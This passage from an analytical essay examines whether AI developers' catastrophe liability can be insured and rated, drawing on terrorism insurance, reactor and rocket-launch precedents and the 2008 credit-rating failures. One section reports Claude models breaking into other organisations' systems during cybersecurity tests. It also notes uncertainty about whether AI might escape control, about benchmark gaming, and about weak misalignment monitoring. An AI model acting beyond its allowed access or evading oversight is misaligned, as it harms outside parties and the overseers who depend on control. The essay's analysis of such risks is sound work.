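where *n* is the random number of catastrophes by then and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. To use the model, an analyst must know how the losses are distributed, and that requires some idea of what the catastrophes are. The researchers propose that one team should write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters should give each a probability and a cost, again and again, so that more of the unimagined disasters become imagined ones. They want the two teams to stay independent. A team that has spent weeks on a story may well come to find it likely.

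The US Treasury already runs half of this process for terrorism. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Since 2016 the Treasury has collected data from insurers every year, describing an imaginary attack and asking what it would cost them. In one exercise, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the south-west. Insurers had to estimate their claims for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

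Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government set up a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They point out that the existing programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and that nearly all the relevant insurers take part because the law requires all but the smallest to. It can also produce very large loss estimates. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion, 12 times the illustrative $20 billion.

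An exercise like this would help fill in the table's damage column but not its probability column, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened. *Dark Speculation* also asks underwriters for probabilities, but they have much less evidence for those. They know what it costs to close an office district for a month, but not how likely an AI system is to help someone contaminate one. The Treasury's exercise also asks insurers about claims on their own policies, whereas a developer might be liable for a great deal of uninsured harm.

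Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, so an exercise big enough to capture it might look little like the one for terrorism. But they argue that the damage would still be of familiar kinds, since a bioweapon or a cyberattack would cause about the same losses whether or not AI played a part. This seems right, and it is the best argument for trying the exercise. They also note that people thought terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and that a thriving industry now insures it. That argument is weaker, because the industry thrives partly on the federal government's promise to pay most of the losses above a certain threshold.

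Insurers' experience supports writing the scenarios, even without probabilities. Trout notes that before September 11, American insurers generally included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion. Life insurers had long modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but many insurers of business interruption had never considered a long lockdown and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers price risks competently once they have recognised them, but fail badly when they have not.

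### Evaluations and near-misses

Developers and outside testers produce a lot of data about AI systems, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use test results in place of the claims data they lack. This should work for small, frequent failures. If a customer-service agent invents a refund in 3 of 10,000 test conversations, an insurer can estimate the losses by multiplying that rate by the number of real conversations and the average refund. For a catastrophe, a test may show that a model can do something dangerous, but the insurer would still need to know how often somebody will get it to do so, whether the safeguards will hold, and how much damage will result.

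Testers also sometimes lack tests hard enough to find a model's limits. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed before, and METR could not use those tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

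Tests of a model's intentions are less settled than tests of its abilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months, whereas insurance policies usually last a year.

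Near-misses are more like claims, since something has gone wrong. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to count these cases. Staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. They found a fourth in a set of transcripts they had missed. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

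An insurer would find it hard to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from these four incidents. All four happened in tests built by the same outside company and shared a cause, so they are closer to one accident than to four. None did catastrophic damage, so someone would have to estimate how often such an incident might. If near-misses like these happen four times a year and one in 100 would turn into a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 4%. If one in 10,000 would, it is 0.04%. An insurer cannot tell from the number of near-misses which rate is right.

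Near-misses are more useful for prevention. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool data on them and cite a project that used insurers' records of malpractice claims to find safer ways of giving anaesthetics. Premiums fell and more insurers offered cover. But anaesthetists treat patients every day, and the project had real injuries to learn from.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

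A solvency rater might hope to rely on the judgment of an expert who has examined the company from the inside. METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 are a current example of such judgment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other things, the danger that its models are misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Its main claims are qualitative. It describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed as "very unlikely". An insurer would need a yearly probability and a sum of money.

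In October, three METR researchers examined this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The researchers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

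This is useful to an insurer, but not reassuring. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do enough harm, it may rise with the next model, which a guarantee lasting several years would also cover. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rater who read only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring.

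METR has since had much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published that same October, announced that the company had begun to treat a METR team much like employees for this purpose. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the next month, drew on a good deal of non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

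According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for this judgment, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Greater access gave METR better evidence, but METR still did not put a number on "low". A $20 billion liability has an expected cost of $200 million a year if "low" means 1% a year, but $2 million if it means 0.01%.

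### The reply from reactors and satellites

Optimists can reply that insurers have never waited for a complete loss record. Insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors when both were new and have stayed in business since.

In the reactor case, insurers with their own money at stake judged the risk better than the government's experts. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from the premiums for American nuclear plants and found that insurers were assuming serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had put it at once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents showed that the insurers were closer. For a $20 billion liability, the official figure would imply an expected cost of $1 million a year and the insurers' figure $50 million. Some of the difference may reflect ordinary caution, since insurers tend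 to charge extra when they are unsure.

But the insurers had estimated how often a reactor core would be damaged, and they did not have to estimate the full cost of a meltdown, because policy limits capped what they would pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided a government backstop for losses above those limits. Trout notes that the maximum cover from American Nuclear Insurers, adjusted for inflation, is not substantially higher now than in 1957. Six decades of successful pricing have therefore not led the insurers to cover much more of a worst-case loss.

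Reactors also produce comparable experience much faster than AI developers do. A fleet of 100 similar reactors gains 600 reactor-years in six years, and a reactor works in much the same way from one year to the next. An insurer that covers the loss of a satellite itself knows the largest possible claim before launch, because it is the insured value. These precedents suggest that insurers could put a cautious price on a limited layer of AI risk, such as the first $500 million, but they don't show that anyone could say whether $20 billion is the right total.

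### How the US government sizes a rocket accident

For each rocket launch, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the "maximum probable loss" from damage to other people's property. The launch company must buy that much liability insurance or show that it has the money.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) defines a launch's maximum probable loss as the greatest loss that one can reasonably expect. For injuries and damage to the public, the FAA counts a loss as reasonably expected if its probability is at least about one in ten million. For government property, the threshold is one in 100,000. By the rule of three, confirming a probability of one in ten million from the record alone would take 30 million launches without an accident. The FAA relies on models instead. It estimates how many people an accident could kill or seriously injure, multiplies that number by a fixed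 cost per casualty, and adds an allowance for property damage. Since 2016 it has estimated casualties with software that simulates a range of possible accidents.

The required cover for claims by the public is also capped at $500 million, or at the most the world market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. Most launches need far less. The average requirement was about $99 million per launch, according to *Commercial Space Launches*, a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. If claims exceed the private insurance, the government may pay the excess up to a further limit, about $3.1 billion in 2017, if Congress appropriates the money. An estimate that is too low therefore moves part of the cost from the launch company to taxpayers. The FAA (2021) told Congress that the accuracy of its method directly affects the probability that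 the government will have to pay.

Government auditors have found flaws in the FAA's method. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) reports that the FAA had probably overestimated the number of casualties, by using an unrealistic scenario, and underestimated the cost of each one. It had kept that cost at $3 million since 1988, although consumer prices had roughly doubled. The FAA corrected the casualty numbers and lowered its allowance for property damage, and both changes tended to reduce the insurance that companies had to buy. It did not update the $3 million figure because it gave priority to other work, such as reviewing licence applications. As of September 2025, it planned to propose an update in early 2026. GAO (2018) also found that the FAA had changed the rest of the method without reconsidering its probability thresholds, which determine how the risk is divided between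 the companies and the government.

The FAA's method has these faults even with good data. The FAA knows how much a rocket weighs, where it will fly and how many people live underneath. No one has comparable data for an AI model, which may have millions of users and can do harm in places its developer knows nothing about. If a regulator copied the calculation for AI, most of the inputs would be guesses, and a figure based on a one-in-ten-million probability would look far more exact than it was.

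Legislators could more easily copy the division of labour, in which a public body sets the sum and a rater judges only the guarantor's solvency, much as in Trout's proposed mandate. They could also copy the ceiling, but losses would reach it much sooner. If the ceiling were the roughly $500 million in cover that insurers might sell today, the other 97.5% of the illustrative $20 billion would have to come from the developer's own assets, the government or the victims, and legislators would have to decide which.

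## Why did the highest ratings fail in 2008?

A rater that judges only a guarantor's solvency can still misjudge it. In 2007 and 2008 the three largest credit rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, proved badly wrong about securities backed by risky mortgages, and then about several companies that had guaranteed those securities. The guarantors more closely resemble an insurer of AI catastrophes, but their failure is hard to understand without knowing what happened to the mortgages.

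### How risky mortgages became top-rated securities

In 2008 Moody's showed a New York Times writer a typical deal, a pool of 2,393 subprime mortgages with a total face value of $430 million. Subprime loans go to people with poor credit records. A bank moves the loans into a separate legal entity, which sells securities to investors and pays them from the homeowners' repayments. The entity ranks the investors' claims instead of giving everyone an equal share, which makes some claims safer than the average loan and others riskier. Holders of junior claims take the first losses in return for a higher yield, and holders of senior claims lose money only once the claims below them are worthless.

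Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. Together they back a junior claim and a senior claim of $1 each. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do. If defaults are independent, the junior claim fails 19% of the time and the senior claim fails 1% of the time (10% × 10%). But if the two bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than the bonds.

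Most real cases fall in between. If *p* is each bond's probability of default and *ρ* is the correlation between the two defaults, the senior claim fails with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.2, the senior claim fails 2.8% of the time. If the analyst has also misjudged the bonds and *p* is really 15%, it fails 4.8% of the time. The bonds are then 1.5 times as risky as the analyst believed, but the senior claim's failure rate is nearly five times the 1% that the analyst would have calculated by assuming independence.

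Banks found it hard to sell the lower-ranking claims, so they pooled those too and issued new ranked claims on that pool. These were a form of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, the general name for ranked claims on a pool of debts. In the two-bond example, the junior claims from two separate pairs could back a new senior claim that fails 3.6% of the time if all four bonds are independent. That would make it safer than any of the original bonds, although it consists entirely of their riskiest parts. By 2006, 55% of CDOs by value had other structured securities as their collateral, up from 2.6% in 1998.

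To see how errors build up, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and half its value could be recovered if it did. Defaults in the same pool had a correlation of 0.2. The middle claim on each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of the pool's value, and the senior claim absorbed any losses above 12%. They then pooled the 40 middle claims and divided that pool in the same way. The table gives some of the resulting ratings, without plus and minus signs.

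| Claim | Original estimates | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior claim on a first pool | AAA | AAA | A | A |
| Middle claim on a first pool | BBB | B | CCC | BB |
| Middle claim on the second pool | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | B |

If the default probability doubles, the rating of the senior claim on a first pool falls, but its expected payoff drops by only 0.01%. The middle claim on the second pool also starts at AAA, but it loses half its expected payoff. Raising the default probability from 5% to 7.5% would leave the bonds themselves in the BB range but lower this claim from AAA to BBB. The simulation also understates the risk by treating defaults in different pools as independent, since a nationwide fall in house prices would hit all the pools at once.

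### What the models left out

An AAA rating implies very precise knowledge of default risk. In the historical figures that Fitch used for its CDO model, corporate bonds rated AAA defaulted at 0.02% a year and those in the lowest investment grade at 0.75%. Ten grades cover that range. Analysts had decades of data on corporate defaults, but large-scale subprime lending was new. It grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, and borrowers' credit quality fell over that period.

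Robert Rodriguez, the head of an investment firm, described a conference call in March 2007 on which a colleague questioned Fitch's analysts about their model. The analysts said it assumed house prices would keep rising by a low or mid single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA securities if prices fell by 2% a year. So Fitch's analysts knew which assumption the ratings depended on and roughly what would happen if it failed, but investors could not tell this from the ratings.

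According to Coval and colleagues, Fitch, Moody's and S&P also each offered CDO software that used a version of the same technique, known as a copula. It draws correlated random scores for the loans and counts a loan as defaulting if its score falls below a cut-off. A second AAA rating confirmed very little if both agencies had underestimated the correlation, though an investor might have taken it as independent confirmation.

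The loans were also more alike than they looked. Benmelech and Dlugosz report in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that housing securities made up about 70% of CDO collateral, mostly from mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. A CDO could hold claims on thousands of homeowners in different states and still depend mainly on house prices.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* records that in April 2007 Moody's expected subprime mortgages from 2006 to lose 6% to 8% of their value. Moody's later raised its estimate to between 14% and 18%, and then to 22% in the autumn of 2008, according to *Ambac and MBIA placed on review for downgrade*. If junior claims absorbed the first losses, up to 20% of the pool, a senior claim would lose nothing at 18% but would lose money at 22%.

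### The scale of the downgrades

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis, found that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. In 2006, Moody's rated about 30 of them AAA every working day. By comparison, only six American private-sector companies held an AAA rating in early 2010. In an opening statement reproduced in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, the commission's chairman put the value of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 at $869 billion. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

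A downgrade is a change of opinion, and an investor in a downgraded security may still be repaid in full, so the 83% does not measure losses. But many of these downgrades were drastic. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 500 securities that agencies downgraded by more than ten notches each in November 2007. Of 30 AAA claims on CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to junk (below investment grade). An index of BBB mortgage securities from early 2007 fell from about 98 cents on the dollar to roughly 5 cents by August 2008.

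The agencies were also slow to lower their ratings. National Mortgage News reported that in one early round, Moody's downgraded $33.4 billion of subprime securities from 2006 while affirming the top rating on $258.6 billion of others. Moody's said it expected its ratings to be less volatile afterwards.

### The bond insurers sold their own rating

Bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA promised to pay a bond's interest and principal if the borrower did not. They are a closer parallel to an AI insurer because they were guarantors, and customers bought their guarantees largely for the rating that came with them. Suppose a town would pay 5% interest on its own credit but 4.6% if its bonds were rated AAA. A guarantee from an AAA insurer raises the bonds to AAA, so the town saves money if the guarantee costs less than 0.4% a year. It would gain nothing from a guarantee by an insurer rated below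 the town itself. By 2007 the bond insurers had also guaranteed large amounts of mortgage securities.

In December 2007 all three agencies affirmed the AAA ratings of MBIA and Ambac. In January 2008 Moody's and S&P began new reviews, and Ambac's shares fell by as much as 65% in a day, according to InvestmentNews' *Ambac, MBIA shares dive on ratings fears* (2008). In February S&P ran extra stress tests on the insurers' mortgage guarantees. It then cut XL Capital Assurance, a smaller competitor, six notches from AAA to A-, but kept MBIA at AAA with a negative outlook, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Takes Bond Insurer Rating Actions* (2008). On June 5, S&P cut both MBIA and Ambac to AA. Two weeks later Moody's cut Ambac by three notches and MBIA by five, to A2.

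The Bond Buyer's *Ambac, MBIA Lose Their Moody's Triple-As* quotes Moody's reasons for downgrading Ambac, which were larger expected losses on mortgages, difficulty in raising money, and poor prospects for new business. The rating agencies were partly responsible for the last of these, because customers had less reason to buy a guarantee once they doubted that the insurers would stay AAA. The loss of new business then became a ground for cutting the rating. An insurer of cars and homes can survive a small downgrade because its customers still need cover, but a company whose product is its own rating is much less able to.

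Guarantees on mortgage securities carried nearly pure wrong-way risk. Buyers needed a guarantee only if mortgages went badly, which was also when the guarantor had losses on all its other mortgage guarantees. The insurer's rating described its strength across all the scenarios the agencies considered likely, most of which did not include a housing crash. Investors who held both a failing security and its guarantee were relying on two ratings that both depended on house prices.

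A legal minimum rating might not have protected them. Moody's cut MBIA by five notches to A2, which is in the middle of the A range, so a statute that accepted an A from any major agency would still have accepted MBIA. The agencies' opinions also would not always have been available. In June 2008, Ambac asked Fitch to stop rating it (PropertyCasualty360, 2008).

### How a downgrade brought down AIG

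American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers. Its AIG Financial Products division sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers the loss if a security defaults. The division had sold protection on $441 billion of assets, including $57.8 billion of securities related to subprime mortgages, according to HousingWire. These swaps were effectively guarantees, but no rule required AIG to set aside capital for them, as rules did for insurance policies.

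The contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral to the buyers if the protected securities lost value or if agencies cut AIG's own rating. This was a sensible precaution for each buyer, who would then hold the money if AIG failed. But it meant that AIG would need cash immediately if it was downgraded.

On May 20, 2008, AIG raised $20 billion from private investors, the same sum as in the running illustration. By August 6 it had posted $16.5 billion in collateral, according to ProPublica's timeline. An August analysis quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission listed the rating triggers among six concerns about AIG, along with its limited standby credit and heavy investment losses. Most of those losses came from a separate business that lent out securities and put much of the cash it received for them into mortgage assets. Two parts of the company were therefore exposed to the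 same fall in house prices.

In the second week of September, with the investment bank Lehman Brothers close to bankruptcy, AIG warned the Federal Reserve that Lehman's failure might lead rating agencies to downgrade AIG, and that it did not have the cash to meet the collateral calls that would follow. PropertyCasualty360 reported that AIG's managers gave September 16 as the last day they could act.

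Moody's, S&P and Fitch cut AIG's rating on September 15, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy. AIG then had to find additional collateral, which ProPublica puts at $14.5 billion. Timothy Geithner, who then ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later put it at $20 billion, according to Life Insurance International's *Countering criticism of the Federal*. On September 16 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The company was minutes from bankruptcy, according to Insurance Journal's *Timeline of U.S. Government’s Rescue, Sale of AIG* (2012).

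The first loan was not enough, so AIG and the Federal Reserve agreed on another $37.8 billion on October 8, and in November the government restructured the whole rescue. Federal agencies eventually authorised $182.3 billion of aid, according to GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011). AIG lost $61 billion in the last quarter of 2008. The government sold the last of its stake in December 2012.

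The companies that had bought AIG's protection benefited from the bailout. A vehicle set up by the New York Fed bought more than $62 billion of CDOs from them, and in return they cancelled their swaps. According to Insurance Journal's *GAO Report Raises Questions About New York Fed in 2008 AIG Bailout* (2011), GAO found that the New York Fed had asked the companies for discounts but gave up before some of them had replied. AIG's guarantees held because the public backed them, so a regulator who looked only at whether the beneficiaries got their money would wrongly conclude that AIG had been a good guarantor.

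AIG ran out of cash before anyone could establish whether its assets exceeded its debts. Victims of an AI catastrophe would face a similar problem if an insurer could not sell its assets quickly, or could sell them only at a fraction of their usual price. Suppose an insurer holds $25 billion of shares and would owe $20 billion under its policy after a catastrophe. Its accounts would look healthy beforehand, but if the catastrophe caused a market crash that cut the shares' value by 30%, the insurer would have $17.5 billion and could not pay in full.

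### Did ratings of ordinary companies hold up better?

Defenders of the agencies can say that mortgage securities were a special case. An analyst who rates a single company does not need to estimate how thousands of defaults are correlated, and a modest error about the company does not grow into a large one. Coval and colleagues make much the same distinction. In their simulation, the mistake that lowered a CDO claim from AAA to BBB barely changed the ratings of the underlying bonds. The agencies were also far more sparing with AAA ratings for companies, giving them to fewer than 1% of corporate issues, compared with roughly 60% of structured securities worldwide.

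The record of insurers supports this. Insurers rated A or above by AM Best have failed at a low rate since 2001, a period that includes the crisis, though that rate leaves out any insurer that survived through a public rescue. Geithner described AIG's insurance businesses as stable and blamed the parent company's financial activities, but nobody could separate the two in time. AM Best looks at an insurer's parent, as it did with the invented insurer Waystar, but it cut AIG's ratings only once the crisis had arrived.

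Ratings of ordinary companies have also failed. The energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom kept high credit ratings until a few days before they filed for bankruptcy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. Ambac, MBIA and AIG were all single companies too, and the analysts who rated them could not avoid the question of correlation, because each company had made many promises that would fall due together. The defence therefore works for an insurer with many unrelated risks but not for one whose solvency depends on a single event. An insurer of AI catastrophes would be in the second group unless its AI policies were small compared with its capital.

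Another defence is that everyone made the same mistake. Witt (2010), a former managing director at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that almost every major participant in the capital markets had failed to see the size of the housing bubble, and that the agencies got more blame than they deserved. This is a fair defence against blame, though Rodriguez's colleague had asked Fitch the right question in March 2007. It is less helpful to a regulator, because if raters tend to miss what the whole market misses, their certificates add little protection when the market is wrong. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive told the Senate that the company was "certainly not satisfied" with how its ratings had performed.

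### Which faults would an AI guarantee share?

AI insurers would have even less data than subprime lenders, who had at least a decade of defaults to study, although house prices did not fall nationally in those years. Fitch's model failed when conditions went outside those of the previous 50 years, and an AI insurer's model would have no comparable history to draw on.

Hidden correlation could also mislead raters of AI catastrophe guarantees. Suppose an insurer guarantees a developer's $20 billion and a reinsurer promises to pay if the insurer cannot. Each has a 1% chance of failing after a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, victims go unpaid after one catastrophe in 10,000. If both companies would fail for the same reason, such as heavy claims from other businesses that used the same AI model, victims go unpaid after one in 100. As with the two bonds, a rater who grades each company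 separately and correctly could still underestimate the chance that the whole guarantee fails by a factor of 100.

The danger of a single shared model is less certain. The agencies' capital models for insurers currently differ, but none has its own history of AI losses, so they might all rely on the same small group of modelling firms or evaluators. A second rating would then add little to the first, as with the copula.

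Some of the problems of 2008 would not arise with a plain AI policy. Nobody would re-pool thousands of AI guarantees, so errors would not build up as they did in the second round of CDOs. A milder version of this problem could return if insurers divided the $20 billion into layers. The company covering losses between $15 billion and $20 billion would pay only after the layers below had run out, and its risk, like a senior claim's, would be very sensitive to errors in estimating extreme losses. Raters would also study a handful of guarantors instead of 30 new securities a day. An AI insurer would normally pay for its own rating, as the sellers of mortgage securities did, but raters would have less business to compete for.

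Liability insurers do not usually have to give their customers collateral after a downgrade, so they can avoid the kind of cash crisis AIG had. A regulator who added a clause requiring this collateral to protect victims would need to make sure the insurer had the cash in advance. Congress has since told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, but private contracts can still contain rating triggers.

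An AI guarantee would also be easier to stress-test than the bond insurers' guarantees in one respect, because the rater would not have to estimate the size of the claims. When S&P stress-tested MBIA in February 2008, the result depended on how large it assumed the mortgage losses would be. No one expected every guaranteed bond to default, so analysts had to choose a plausible level of loss, and they chose one that was too low. With a single $20 billion policy, the rater could test a loss of the full $20 billion. It would still have to judge how much the same event would reduce the value of the insurer's investments and weaken its reinsurers, and analysts missed connections of that kind at AIG.

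## Does it matter who pays the rater?

An insurer normally pays for its own rating. Economists call this issuer-pays, because bond issuers pay the big credit rating agencies in the same way. The people who rely on a rating can usually read it for free. If a law required a developer to show $20 billion of assurance, the developer's insurer would choose and pay the rater, rather than the regulator or any future victims.

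The insurer wants a high rating, which is not always an accurate one. If the law accepts ratings from several agencies, a strict rater may lose the customer to a lenient one. The agencies reply that their business depends on being trusted. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which compares ratings paid for by issuers and by investors, gives the usual version of their argument, that investors' confidence is worth too much to an agency to risk for any single fee.

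### Weighing a fee against a franchise

Whether concern for its reputation keeps a rater honest depends on the numbers. Suppose a rater earns $5 million a year from an insurer of AI catastrophes and would lose the account if it graded the insurer honestly. The rater's whole business is worth $500 million, but would be worth nothing if the public learned that it had been lenient. Only a catastrophe would reveal the leniency, and the chance of one is 0.5% a year. The expected loss from leniency is therefore 0.5% of $500 million, or $2.5 million a year, which is less than the $5 million a year the rater keeps by being lenient.

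Leniency is more profitable than honesty whenever *f* > *qR*, where *f* is the yearly fee, *q* is the yearly chance of exposure and *R* is the value of the franchise. For the two to be equally profitable here, the chance of exposure would have to be 1% a year or the franchise would have to be worth $1 billion. A manager who approved the lenient rating and stayed for 20 years would have about a 90% chance of retiring before it was exposed.

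Other plausible figures favour honesty. If there were a 60% chance that the insurer would keep the rater despite an honest grade, leniency would protect only $2 million a year on average. An agency with a $2 billion franchise would expect to lose $10 million a year by being lenient, which is twice the fee.

But the example also assumes that exposure would ruin the rater, which may be wrong, since Moody's, S&P and Fitch all survived the 2008 financial crisis. They could say that nearly everyone had missed the housing bubble, and a rater could make a similar excuse after an AI catastrophe. If the public had an even chance of accepting that excuse, the expected cost of leniency would fall to $1.25 million.

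The reputational argument is much stronger for ordinary insurance. A car insurer receives claims every year, so a lenient rating might have a 10% chance of being exposed each year. The rater's expected loss would then be $50 million a year, ten times the fee. AM Best's good record with ordinary insurers is consistent with the argument, but it is weak evidence about how a rater would treat an insurer that might not fail for centuries.

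### When reputation is enough

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the same comparison. A rater receives a private signal that an investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposed rating before investors do and pays only if it decides to publish it, so a bad rating earns the rater nothing. Investors can discover that the rater lied only if the investment defaults.

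If a bad investment defaults with probability *p*, and the signal is right with probability *e*, a rater that reports a bad signal as good gets caught with probability *ep*. It inflates the rating if the fee is larger than *ep* times the value of its reputation. With a perfect signal and a *p* of 0.5%, that threshold is the $2.5 million in the example. Better analysis can raise *e* to 1 at most, so it does little to deter inflated ratings when *p* is tiny. The model also assumes that after a default investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake, which Bolton and colleagues admit is somewhat extreme.

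Some investors in the model take the rater's conflict of interest into account, and others take ratings at face value. Raters are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value, as in a boom. A regulator who had to accept any A rating would in effect be one of these trusting investors, even if they privately doubted the rating.

Competition between raters can make things worse. In the model, a market with two raters is often less efficient than a market with one, even though two honest opinions contain more information, because the issuer can publish the better rating and suppress the other. This practice, called rating shopping, can mislead a regulator even if every rater is honest. Suppose an insurer deserves a B++, and each of four agencies has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly giving it an A. The insurer then has a 34% chance of getting at least one A,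 so a law that accepted an A from any of the four would more than triple the error rate of relying on a single agency.

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) present a model in which reputation keeps a rater honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If rating those products becomes a major source of income, the rater is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough.

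An agency that rates thousands of ordinary insurers would have much more to lose from leniency towards an AI insurer than a new agency that rates only AI insurers. Suppose the new agency has a franchise worth $500 million and ten clients, each paying $5 million. If any of ten independent catastrophes, each with a 0.5% yearly chance, could expose its leniency, the yearly chance of exposure would be 4.9% and the expected cost about $24 million, against $50 million in fees. If all ten insurers would fail in the same catastrophe, the expected cost would be only $2.5 million, a twentieth of the fees.

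Cole and Cooley, in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, do not accept the pessimistic view. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments. They accept that some distortion remains because buyers need not reveal the ratings they have bought, but they blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than who pays. They may well be right about borrowers who default often enough for investors to check the ratings, but their argument is harder to believe for a guarantee that has never had a claim.

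The value of a rater's reputation also changes over time. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro include fees, default rates and competition for analysts among the things that affect it. Competition for analysts could matter for AI, since a rater would need people who understand frontier models, and developers can pay them more than a rating agency can.

### Evidence that payment affects ratings

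S&P used to sell its ratings to investors. In July 1974 it began charging issuers instead, four years after Moody's had done so, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

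S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. The rise lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by about 0.1 percentage points, which was worth $51,000 a year to an average issuer in 1974. It occurred only in bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which looks more like a conflict of interest than an improvement in S&P's information. S&P could have become better informed because issuers who pay for ratings also share more confidential information.

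The effect of competition is less settled. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Where it gained more share, ratings from S&P and Moody's rose, matched bond yields less closely, and became worse at predicting default. In one test, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

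Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had simply expanded in industries where default was hard to predict, and found that accounting ratios predicted default no worse in the industries where it grew. They also used each industry's 1995 market share to predict Fitch's later growth, so that later events could not be driving the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question with their own controls for such hidden causes, so the argument should not rest on Becker and Milbourn's finding alone.

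*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* finds that from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also finds that stronger regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

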